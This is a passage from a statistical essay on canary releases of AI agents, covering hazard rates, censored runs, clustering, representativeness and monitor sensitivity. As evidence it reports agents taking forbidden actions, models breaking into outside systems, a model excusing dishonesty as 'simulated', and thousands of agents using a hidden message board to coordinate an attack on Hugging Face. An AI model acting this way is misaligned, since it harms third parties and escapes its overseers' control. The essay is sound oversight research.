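The rule of three also applies to hazard rates: after T run-hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3/T per hour. At 95% confidence, a thousand half-hour runs without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.3% for further half-hour runs, but they are compatible with a rate of up to 11% for twenty-hour runs.

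Measuring exposure in hours also helps when the mix of short and long runs changes. If 990 runs in a cohort last half an hour and ten last 20 hours, the ten long runs supply 29% of the run-hours. If long runs grow from 1% to 10% of all runs after release and the failure rate per hour stays the same, the failure rate per run rises to 3.5 times its earlier level.

Clock time can be a poor measure of exposure. An agent that waits 50 minutes for a test to finish has few chances to do harm in that time, so a company might count tool calls instead. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) counts attempts and requires investigators to choose the unit in advance and keep it throughout.

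### A hazard that changes during the run

A constant hazard is convenient, but nothing guarantees it. The general tool is the survival curve, S(t), the share of runs that have not failed by time t. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, then:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

A common choice for a changing hazard is the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k the shape. The hazard falls during the run if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Here are three hypothetical agents that all fail in 1 of 20,000 half-hour runs:

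| Shape k | Hazard during the run | Chance that a twenty-hour run fails | Expected failures in 1,000 such runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | falls | 1 in 2,200 | 0.5 |
| 1 | constant | 1 in 500 | 2 |
| 1.5 | rises | 1 in 80 | 13 |

A company that counts failures in half-hour runs will expect the same number from all three. The time of each failure gives some information about the shape, but estimating k from these times would take dozens of failures, and the company will probably see none.

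The hazard plausibly depends on what has already happened in a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that edits by one coding agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference, since they produce more failed edits. The paper also models a run in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an error has a 5% chance of causing a failure at each step while it is present. The hazard starts at zero, because no error is present yet, and then rises. If the agent never corrects an error, the hazard levels off at about 3% per step and only 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 50% chance of correcting the error at each step, the hazard levels off at 0.26% and 77% survive.

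### The half-life debate

The best-known attempt to measure how failure depends on task length uses the tests behind METR's time horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard fits the results roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. Under a constant hazard, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

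Two features of the tests limit their use in a release decision. First, they count a run as a failure whenever the agent doesn't solve the task, even if it stopped without doing any harm, and they may count a run as a success even if the agent deleted somebody's files while solving the task. Second, they measure a task's length by how long it takes a human. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, by a factor that varies with the model, task and setup, so a hazard per human-hour can't be converted directly into a hazard per run-hour.

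In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to the same tests. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most advanced ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton took this to mean that the hazard falls as the task goes on, and falls more steeply for humans, who may be better at correcting their own mistakes. Ord accepted the result within two weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

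If that were right, each further hour of a long run would be less risky than the last, but agents would be less dependable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours, a constant hazard gives 99% success on tasks of up to 1.7 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives it only up to about six seconds. METR's curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull, yet its 99% horizons are about twenty times as long, so Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". Even the 50% horizons are imprecise. METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

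### Why curves across tasks can't settle it

Ord's 2025 paper had already mentioned another explanation in a footnote. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 1 per hour and the other half 0.1 per hour. The average hazard starts at 0.55 per hour. Each task's hazard stays the same, but after three hours the average has dropped to 0.16 because the agent has failed at nearly all the hard tasks and those still running are mostly easy.

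METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that different hazard shapes within tasks can produce the same curve across tasks. METR's curve has the form S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/H)^β), where H is the 50% horizon. In Zhao's model, each task's difficulty multiplies its hazard throughout, and any Weibull shape k ≥ β within tasks can produce this curve exactly. With β = 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). Similarly, a Weibull fit of 0.6 across tasks shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of unequal difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's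 range for the best models.

Running each task more than once provides the missing information, as long as the runs are independent. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is:

P(both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

At the 50% horizon, with β = 0.8, this is 33% for a shape of 0.8, 36% for a constant hazard and 43% for a shape of 2. The more often two runs of the same task agree, the more of the curve's decline comes from differences between tasks, so the hazard within each task could still be rising.

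This method gives no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's repeated runs. For nine of the ten leading models in the newer of METR's two data releases, the main analysis suggests a rising hazard. That result is fragile, because it disappears for all ten models when Zhao uses only the tasks that people had been timed on. It also depends on what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task.

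### Checking the steps inside a run

METR's data record only whether the agent completed the task, so they usually can't show whether the prefix assumption is false. Zhao tested it with chains of simple calculations, in which a program can check every step. The model Qwen3-8B attempted each of 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it ended at 48. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

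For a release decision, a short run may not be equivalent to the start of a long one. An agent with no recorded failures on half-hour tasks could be less reliable even in the first half-hour of a twenty-hour task, for instance because the longer task comes with more files and instructions.

Checkpoints also show how the hazard develops within a run, without the prefix assumption. If the average hazard never rises, the chance of getting 48 steps right must be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In Zhao's first experiment, the 48-step chance was about 50 percentage points below that square, so for at least some chains the risk built up faster in the second half. Zhao's other experiments showed the same pattern. The experiments used small models doing arithmetic without tools, and agents at work may behave differently.

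For coding agents, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used a method that takes more computation. It restarted the agent many times from points along each of 47 failed runs, which were 40 to 100 steps long, and recorded how often the agent then succeeded. The step that lowered the chance of success most came a median of 28% of the way through the run. The agent went wrong within the first five steps in four runs, and it never went wrong only at the last step.

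*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 1,794 coding runs in which failures typically began early and became visible late. A company that stops watching after the first quarter of a run may miss a failure that is already certain to happen.

### Harmful actions and the ways a run can end

Harmful actions need a different model from task failure, because an agent can complete its task, stop safely or do something forbidden, and whichever happens first usually ends the run. Bouke calls these competing hazards. On each attempt, let s be the chance that the agent completes the task, g the chance that it stops safely and e the chance that it takes a forbidden action that succeeds. With h = s + g + e, all constant, the chance of a successful forbidden action within K attempts is:

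F(K) = e/h × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose the agent completes its task on 10% of attempts, stops safely on 1% and does something forbidden on 0.1%. The chance of a forbidden action within 100 attempts is then 0.9%. If the task is impossible, the chance rises to 6.1% because the agent keeps going for longer, although it is no more likely to misbehave on any one attempt. Bouke calculates from developers' published figures that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved.

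A cohort with mostly solvable tasks can therefore look safe because its runs end early. Bouke also divides e into the chance that the agent attempts a forbidden action and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. A company that records blocked attempts can estimate the first chance even if no attempt has yet succeeded.

### Failures that begin late

For some failures, the hazard is zero at first and rises only after something has changed. Suppose the company tells its agent never to touch the customer database. After about six hours of work, the text of the run becomes too long for the model, and the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The summary sometimes omits the instruction, and from then on the agent alters the database once per 1,000 run-hours on average. If τ is the time at which the danger begins, the chance of failure in a run of length L is:

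P(failure) = 1 − e^(−λ(L − τ)) if L is greater than τ, and 0 otherwise

This failure would never appear in a million 5-hour runs, but 100 runs of 20 hours each, with 14 hours per run in which it could occur, would have a 75% chance of showing it at least once.

The example is realistic. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, cites a study, *Governance decay*, which found that this kind of compression can silently erase safety constraints. OpenAI had to train its long-running model to remember instructions better. Small risks also add up when compression is repeated. If each summary had a 99% chance of preserving an instruction, the instruction would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 summaries.

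An agent's stored memory can have a similar effect across many separate runs. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) found that agents can deteriorate as their stored memory changes, even when nobody alters the model, and that well-formed replies can mask the decline. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how biases that build up in an agent's memory can move its behaviour away from its original instructions. The hazard for an always-on agent may therefore depend on the age of its memory and hardly at all on the length of its latest run. If so, following Davidovich and Chamley's advice to compare freshly started servers would hide the problem, because every agent in the cohort would begin with an empty memory.

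Jin and colleagues observed a late failure directly in ReLiveGym, their test environment. In one task, the agent had to deliver a news digest every day for four simulated weeks. One agent based on a Claude Haiku model worked normally for the first week, then slept for three weeks and tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. A one-week canary would have recorded this run as a success. The harness in this task discards old text but always keeps the original instruction, so the agent did not fail because it had lost the instruction.

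Jin and colleagues also found that differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for more of the variation in scores than the choice of model or waking method. They attribute part of this to habits that last for a whole run, such as sleeping too long. Watching one agent for four weeks therefore reveals much less than watching many. They ran each configuration at most six times. With six runs, a late failure that affects one run in ten would go unseen 53% of the time.

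A simulated clock makes long tests practical because it skips the hours when the agent sleeps. But the news and markets in ReLiveGym are recordings that do not react to the agent, so the environment is poorly suited to revealing failures caused by the agent's earlier effects on the world.

Late failures can also differ in kind from early ones. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, in which they could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. Of the agents that gave in during the first six steps, 42.6% gave impulse or craving as their main reason, compared with 16.0% of those that gave in during the last six. Nearly a fifth of the late group cited fatigue. An agent's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of the real cause, but the difference suggests that early failures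 may not predict late ones well.

### Runs that the window cuts off

Even a company that gives its cohort long tasks may stop observing before they finish. Suppose 1,200 twenty-hour runs start evenly over a 24-hour window. Only the runs that start in the first four hours finish within the window, which is 200 runs, or one in six. Statisticians call the other runs censored, because observation ended before they finished or failed.

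The company still observes 14,000 of the 24,000 run-hours, but the missing hours are mostly from late in the runs. It sees 90% of the work that agents do in their first five hours and only 27% of what they do in their last five, so failures that begin late mostly occur in hours it doesn't observe.

Censored runs also distort a simple failure rate. If three of 1,200 runs fail after four hours and three more fail after 16 hours, dividing the six failures by all 1,200 runs gives 0.5%. That is too low because it treats every unfinished run as a success. Leaving out the unfinished runs gives about 3%, which is too high because it keeps every failure but discards most of the runs that had not failed.

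The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids both errors by asking, at each age at which a run fails, how many runs were still under observation at that age. About 1,000 runs were observed for at least four hours, and about 400 for at least 16. The estimated share of runs that survive all 20 hours is:

(1 − 3/1,000) × (1 − 3/400) ≈ 98.95%

The failure rate for a complete run is therefore about 1.05%, twice the simplest estimate. Half of the failures happened after 16 hours, but they account for more than two-thirds of the estimated risk because fewer runs were observed that long. Bogdanov and colleagues used the same method for their agents and treated any still waiting at step 20 as censored.

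The estimate is valid only if the reason for censoring is unrelated to the risk of failure. The end of a fixed window usually meets this condition. It isn't met when users stop runs because the agent is behaving oddly, since those runs are the most likely to fail. If a monitor stops runs, the company should count each stop as a separate type of ending, as Bouke does. Published evaluations rarely separate these cases. Of the 102 that Bouke examined, 79 counted running out of time or budget as a failure, and none reported everything needed to estimate the competing hazards.

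No statistical method can extend the curve beyond the longest observed run without assuming a shape for the hazard. If nobody has watched an agent for more than 20 hours, any estimate for hour 21 depends on that assumption.

### Why one unit of work is a minimum

Google's rule for slow jobs, that the canary must outlast one of them, applies to agents too. The unit of work is then a complete run, and the longest runs matter more than the typical ones. A canary that lasts exactly one unit meets the rule but shows very little, because a run can finish only if it starts at the very first moment. If runs of length L start evenly over a window of length W, the share that finishes is:

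(W − L) / W

If each run takes twenty hours, half of the runs started in a 40-hour window finish within it, and 90% of those started in a 200-hour window do. The company can see every run finish within 44 hours if it starts no new runs after the first 24 hours and watches the existing ones for another 20. Ordinary release schedules do not allow for this extra wait. A company that replaced its agent every day would withdraw each version before most of its long runs had ended.

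Expanding the deployment tenfold every 24 hours has the same problem. In the earlier example, the first three stages contained about 744 runs. If each lasted 20 hours, only about 186 would have finished by the time the agent reached every user.

Google's rule covers duration but not the number of runs. At one failure per 10,000 run-hours, a single complete twenty-hour run has a 0.2% chance of showing the failure, and the company would need 1,500 such runs for a 95% chance. It also needs to allow time for symptoms that appear only after the run ends, such as a damaged file that nobody opens until the following week.

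An always-on agent has no final step, so the company has to decide what counts as one run. It could clear the agent's memory every week and watch the cohort for several full weeks. Limiting the length of ordinary runs has a similar advantage, because users' runs then stay within the hours the cohort covered. With a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 per hour, a company that accepts one failure per 1,000 runs could allow runs of up to ten hours. Bouke derives a general version of this limit and warns that results under one limit may not hold under another, since an agent that knows how much time it has left may act differently. The cohort therefore has to work under the same limit as later users.

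## Runs that share a cause, and cohorts unlike later users

Even if a cohort contains enough long runs and all of them finish, the runs may have too much in common. In the company's 1% cohort, the 10,000 runs might come from 100 users who start 100 runs each. One user's runs involve the same files, the same permissions and similar requests, so if the first few go well, the rest probably will too. The later runs therefore add little evidence, but the rule of three treats all 10,000 as independent, which makes its upper bound on the failure rate too low.

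### How correlation shrinks a sample

Statisticians call a group of related runs, such as one user's runs, a cluster. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. It ranges from 0, where the result of one run gives no extra information about the same user's other runs, to 1, where all of a user's runs end the same way.

When every cluster has m runs, correlation increases the variance of the measured failure rate by a factor called the design effect:

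design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same cluster. The 1 represents each run's own variance, and (m − 1)ρ represents its correlation with the other runs in its cluster. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would measure the failure rate equally well. With 100 runs per user and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so 10,000 runs count as about 1,680. If no run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.18%, compared with 0.03% if all 10,000 runs were independent.

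More runs from the same users soon add little information. A cluster's effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, so with a ρ of 0.05, each user's runs count for at most 20 independent ones. If each of the 100 users started 1,000 runs instead of 100, the cohort would have ten times as many runs, but its effective size would grow only from 1,680 to about 1,960.

Published datasets vary widely in the number of sessions per user. The 4,300 coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded came from 43 developers, an average of 100 each, as in the example. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, fewer than two per person, so clustering by user would hardly reduce the effective sample size.

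Repeating the same task can be even less informative. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models judge each item ten times. The correlation between repeated judgments was 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so ten judgments gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

### Why the correction is rough for rare failures

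A company can't measure ρ for a failure that has never occurred in its cohort, and a more common failure may have a very different ρ. *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, a study of severe complications of pregnancy in one group of hospitals, found a ρ of 0.005 for uterine rupture and 0.334 for severe hypertension. The rarest complications mostly had low values, but a rare agent failure could have a very high ρ if the few situations that cause it do so almost every time.

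Even with a correct ρ, the bound also depends on how failure rates are distributed across users. The design effect corrects a variance, but the chance of seeing no failures depends on the whole distribution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore describes putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials as a "first-order heuristic". For example, ρ is about 0.05 if a few users see the failure in 5% of their runs and everyone else never does. The 95% upper bound after 10,000 runs without a failure is then about 0.15%. If failure rates instead vary smoothly between users, following a beta distribution, the same ρ gives a bound of about 0.085%.

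Both bounds are below the 0.18% from the simple correction, so that correction is cautious in this example. The CDC, the US public health agency, uses a similar correction in its official statistics and reports that it works well for proportions near zero and is generally conservative. Kaur prefers a model that includes the correlation directly, and points out that clustering always makes a clean result more likely than it would be if the runs were independent. An error in ρ matters more than the choice of formula. If the true value were 0.8, the 10,000 runs would count as only about 125 independent runs.

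### Failures concentrated in a few situations

A ρ that high is plausible when the situation largely determines whether an agent fails. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gives an example. Two customers match the same search, but the lookup tool hides the second record or reports only that it exists. Many agents then write to the record they can see, which may belong to the wrong person. If every customer in a cohort had a unique name, this failure would never appear, however many runs the company observed.

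Let a be the share of situations that can trigger a failure, and q the chance that a run in such a situation fails. If a cohort covers k independently chosen situations with m runs in each, then:

P(the cohort shows the failure) = 1 − [1 − a × (1 − (1 − q)^m)]^k

The part in round brackets, 1 − (1 − q)^m, is the chance that m runs reveal the failure in a situation that can trigger it. If 1 situation in 1,000 triggers the failure 80% of the time, the result for 10,000 runs depends on how the company distributes them:

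| Situations | Runs in each | Chance that the cohort shows the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99.97% |

The expected number of failures is eight in every row. With 100 situations, however, about nine in ten cohorts show no failures, and the rest show about 80, nearly always from a single situation. If a cohort with 100 situations shows no failures, up to 3% of situations could still trigger the failure, which gives an overall failure rate of up to 2.4%. This upper bound is 80 times the bound for 10,000 independent runs.

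For a fixed number of runs, trying a new situation is always at least as likely to reveal a failure as repeating an old one. If a situation triggers a failure 80% of the time, a second run there only raises the chance of seeing it from 80% to 96%. Repeats are more useful when the trigger is weak. If a situation causes a failure 5% of the time, one run will usually miss it, but 20 runs will reveal it 64% of the time. Repeats also make sense when new situations are hard to set up, or when a failure has already appeared and the company wants to know how often that situation causes it.

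### What Anthropic's incidents and replication add

The seven Anthropic runs that ended in break-ins can be counted as seven runs, four exercises or one partner, because four of the runs came from one exercise and the same outside partner built all the exercises involved. If the units counted were independent events, the 95% confidence interval for their expected number would be 2.8 to 14.4 for a count of seven, 1.1 to 10.2 for four and 0.025 to 5.6 for one. The upper end is about five times the lower end when each run counts separately, but more than 200 times when all seven count as one event.

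In Anthropic's later simulation, the estimates of q, the chance of failure once the agent is in a triggering situation, are 82% for Claude Mythos 5, about a third for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, and 12% for Sonnet 5, the lowest of the eight models tested. All of these estimates are probably too high because the auditor provoked the agent.

To turn the simulated rates into rates for real use, a company would also need the share of real situations that resemble the simulated one (a). Anthropic doesn't know that share. If it were 1 in 1,000, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action in about 820 of every million runs, and Mythos 5.1 in about 330. If it were 1 in a million, both models would average less than one such run per million. At either share, Mythos 5 would take these actions about two and a half times as often as Mythos 5.1, but uncertainty about the share could change either model's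 estimate a thousandfold.

Developers also can't easily tell in advance which situations are alike. In another simulation, modelled on the attack on Hugging Face, Mythos 5 never attacked the simulated site. Both tasks were cybersecurity exercises that the agent could not complete honestly, so a developer could easily have taken the absence of attacks in this one as evidence about the other.

Small details can matter just as much. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from a point in one of its real incidents and found that it acted against the outside company's system in about 69% of reruns. Adding a notice to the system's output that access was not permitted lowered the figure to about 23%, and most of those reruns only read data. A forceful note from the operator lowered it to zero. Thousands of runs with such a note and without an incident would therefore give little information about runs that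 lack the note.

### Counting and diversifying situations

A developer should therefore count situations as well as runs, and choose a cohort that covers as many different situations as possible. This means recording the task, tools, permissions and environment of every run, limiting how many runs one user contributes, and including teams that work with different systems. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, similarly recommends matching the sampling unit to the dependence between runs, for example by sampling whole users or environments when runs within them are related.

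What counts as a separate situation depends on the failure. If 100 engineers each work on their own code but use the same deployment system, there are 100 situations in which a flaw in how the agent edits code could appear, but only one for a flaw in how it uses the deployment system. A single effective sample size for the whole cohort would hide this difference.

Published results often omit the information needed for this calculation. Kaur discusses a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that Anthropic judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but reported only the number of prompts with a harmful response, so readers can't estimate how often a user would receive one.

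### Staff and early users

Even a cohort with thousands of unrelated situations can mislead if those situations differ from the ones later users will face. A company's own staff know the agent's weaknesses, can ask its developers for help, and mostly work on similar tasks. Early customers tend to be enthusiasts. Both groups may give the agent harder tasks than later users will, or start with easy ones because they don't trust it yet.

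Anthropic has described a case in which staff stood in for users. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which included several training environments designed to teach the model to respect limits. Employees found the version without these environments much more usable, and Anthropic concluded that users would probably prefer it too. Its alignment tests had shown only a small difference between the versions, within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now considers leaving out the environments a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. The employees' preferences may well have matched those of users, but Anthropic could learn little from their everyday use about how the model would behave in rare situations.

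The population of users can also change within weeks. The longest Claude Code turns had been getting longer for months, but between January and mid-February 2026 they became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been wrong. Anthropic suspects the newcomers used the product differently and existing users had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

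### How supervision changes as trust grows

Users supervise an agent differently once they know it. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. In the first example of a limited deployment, 50 engineers started 1,000 runs, or 20 each. If each run is one session, all of these engineers were still in the under-50 group when the trial ended, and their habits would have kept changing after the release.

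Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. Watching can work well for mistakes that develop slowly, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already sent an email. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. A cohort that starts with simple tasks therefore supervises its agents more than later users will.

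Manual approval is weaker protection than it appears. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

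Suppose an agent proposes one such command in every 1,000 runs. If the rates from the experiment hold, the number that gets through depends mainly on the type of check:

| Supervision | Dangerous commands carried out per million runs |
|---|---|
| Auto mode | 110 |
| Manual approval, early in a session | 830 |
| Manual approval, after 50 or more requests | 950 |
| No check | 1,000 |

The loss of attention during a long session raises the failure rate by only about 14%, because the testers caught so little to begin with. Switching off auto mode would increase it ninefold. Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, but at the time of the report, a quarter of all interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The failure rate in an internal cohort could therefore be far lower than among users who bypass those checks, even if both groups had identical tasks. The experiment may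 understate how careful people are, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose.

### When an update creates a different system

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. The change probably made dangerous actions rarer, but failure rates measured before that date come from a system that was supervised differently. Earlier failure rates also come from a different system when a developer replaces the model, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool.

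A single clause in a prompt can change how agents behave. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents each received a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes. The prompts did not mention other agents or say that all four shared the same store. Two of the agents each held half of the information needed for a joint answer. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agents read one another's notes in all 50 trials when the prompt included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting", and in 1 of 50 trials when it did not. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently and got the same result.

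Making such an edit halfway through a limited deployment divides the evidence just as a repair does, even if the developer regards it as minor. If the company's 10,000 clean runs are split across five versions of the agent, with 2,000 runs each, the newest version's own runs give an upper bound of 0.15% on its failure rate, not 0.03%. Lonkar recommends preventing an agent from modifying itself during a canary and treating each changed version as a new candidate.

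*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* lists some changes that come from outside the company, such as a supplier updating the model or a data source becoming outdated. If the company records the version of every component with each run, it can later separate the evidence by version, at least for components whose version it can see.

### Reweighting by task type

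If the cohort and later users differ only in how often they do each type of task, the company can correct the estimate. It measures the failure rate of each type separately, then averages these rates according to the expected mix after release:

expected failure rate = Σ (later share of type j × failure rate of type j in the cohort)

Here is a hypothetical cohort of 10,000 runs:

| Task type | Runs in the cohort | Failures | Failure rate | Share after release |
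|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code repairs | 8,000 | 8 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Data analysis | 1,900 | 19 | 1% | 30% |
| Database migrations | 100 | 3 | 3% | 20% |

The failure rate in the cohort is 0.3%, but the expected rate after release is 0.95%. Most of the expected rate comes from database migrations, for which the company has only 100 runs, three of which failed. The 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from 0.6% to 8.5%, and this uncertainty alone puts the overall rate between about 0.5% and 2.1%. Reweighting removes the bias from the different mix of tasks, but makes the result depend heavily on the task types with the least data.

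Anthropic used this method to look for training episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying its environment was simulated. It graded samples from particular families of tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes showed the behaviour, all within a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. In some of these tasks, a flaw in the environment made the intended solution unavailable. A cohort of 10,000 episodes with the same mix of tasks should contain two or three such cases, but a cohort without those tasks would contain none.

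Reweighting can't help with a type of task that is missing from the cohort. Suppose 5% of later runs will process payroll, but nobody in the cohort has tried this. The company's data are compatible with any payroll failure rate from 0% to 100%, so these runs could add between zero and five percentage points to the overall failure rate. Kaur states the general rule that, without an assumption linking the tested distribution to the later one, a clean result places no upper bound on the rate of harm in later use.

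The cohort can also include a type of task but miss a situation that arises within it. It may contain thousands of runs labelled "update a customer record", but none in which two customers match the same search. Weighting these runs more heavily does not help, because none of them contains the trigger. The company can include such cases in a further trial, or it can release the agent only for the tasks that the cohort covered and keep payroll blocked until it has evidence.

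### When agents affect each other

Comparing the canary with the control assumes that the new version affects only the runs that use it. This assumption can fail even for ordinary websites. In Google's example, a client sends two requests in a row. The canary's response to the first may change the second, which may go to the control. Agents have many more ways to affect each other, because they change files, databases and settings that other agents use.

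Suppose each run of a new version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damaging a shared file, and each damaged file makes ten later runs fail, whichever version they use. If 500 of 10,000 runs use the new version (the canary) and the rest use the old one (the control), there would be 0.5 damaged files and five failed runs on average. The control would have about 95% of the failures because it has 95% of the runs, so both groups would have the same 0.05% failure rate, and comparing them can't reveal the flaw. After a full release, 10,000 runs would damage ten files on average, and about 1% of runs would fail, 20 times the overall rate during the canary.

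Two agents can also cause a failure that neither would cause alone. *CoAgent* (2026) describes how agents that read and write the same data at the same time can leave it in a state they could never produce by working one after the other. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reproduced a similar problem in software that runs many evaluations in parallel, where one attempt could overwrite another's results.

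In July 2026, OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work independently on a difficult cybersecurity test. The agents created a hidden message board in a shared store for software packages, which was not intended for communication. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Because the board linked those 700 runs, they are closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones.

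A company can reduce interference by assigning whole teams to the new or the old version, so that agents that share files run the same version. But this reduces the number of independent clusters. If the 10,000 runs came from ten teams with 1,000 runs each and ρ was still 0.05, they would count as about 196 independent runs, and the upper bound for a cohort with no failures would be about 1.5%.

Another option is to give every agent its own copy of the files and services it uses. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, the two agents with interdependent tasks both found the joint answer in 49 of 50 trials when they shared a store, and in none of 50 when each had its own. Separate copies keep the comparison between versions clean, but they prevent any failure that requires agents to interact. If agents will share files after the release, part of the cohort has to share them too.

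## Failures that happen but are not noticed

A cohort with the right users and tasks can still make an agent look safer than it is, because a company can count only the failures that somebody notices, and sometimes nobody is checking. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* describes an agent that the legal department of a large aerospace company built for sensitive work. When somebody asked how the department would know if the agent stopped working correctly, no one could answer.

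### What a clean record is worth

Monitor sensitivity, s, is the share of failures that the monitoring notices, where monitoring includes automatic alarms, reviewers and complaints. If a run fails with probability p, it produces a noticed failure with probability s × p. The earlier formulas then apply with s·n runs in place of n:

P(at least one noticed failure) = 1 − (1 − s·p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−s·n·p)

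95% upper bound on the failure rate after no alerts ≈ 3 / (s·n)

For a cohort of 10,000 runs, this gives:

| Sensitivity | Equivalent number of fully watched runs | Upper bound after no alerts | Chance of noticing a failure expected three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 300 per million | 95% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 600 per million | 78% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,500 per million | 45% |
| 5% | 500 | 6,000 per million | 14% |

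If there are alerts and x of them turn out to be real failures, the estimated failure rate is x/(s·n).

Monitoring may detect some kinds of failure much more reliably than others, and an average sensitivity doesn't show this. An average of 50% could mean that the monitoring has an even chance of detecting any failure, or that it always detects half of the kinds and never detects the rest. In the second case, even a million runs without an alert would give no information about the kinds it can't detect. A company therefore needs a separate estimate of s for each kind of failure it worries about.

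### Planted cases

The company can't look these numbers up. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood. The most direct way to measure s is to plant failures among the transcripts and count how many the monitoring finds.

If a monitor detects 18 of 20 known failures, the estimate of s, the share of failures it detects, is 90%, with a 95% lower limit of 72%. Using the lower limit, 10,000 runs without an alert give an upper bound of about 420 failures per million runs. This bound has at least 90% confidence, rather than 95%, because the limit on s and the limit on the failure rate each have a 5% chance of being wrong.

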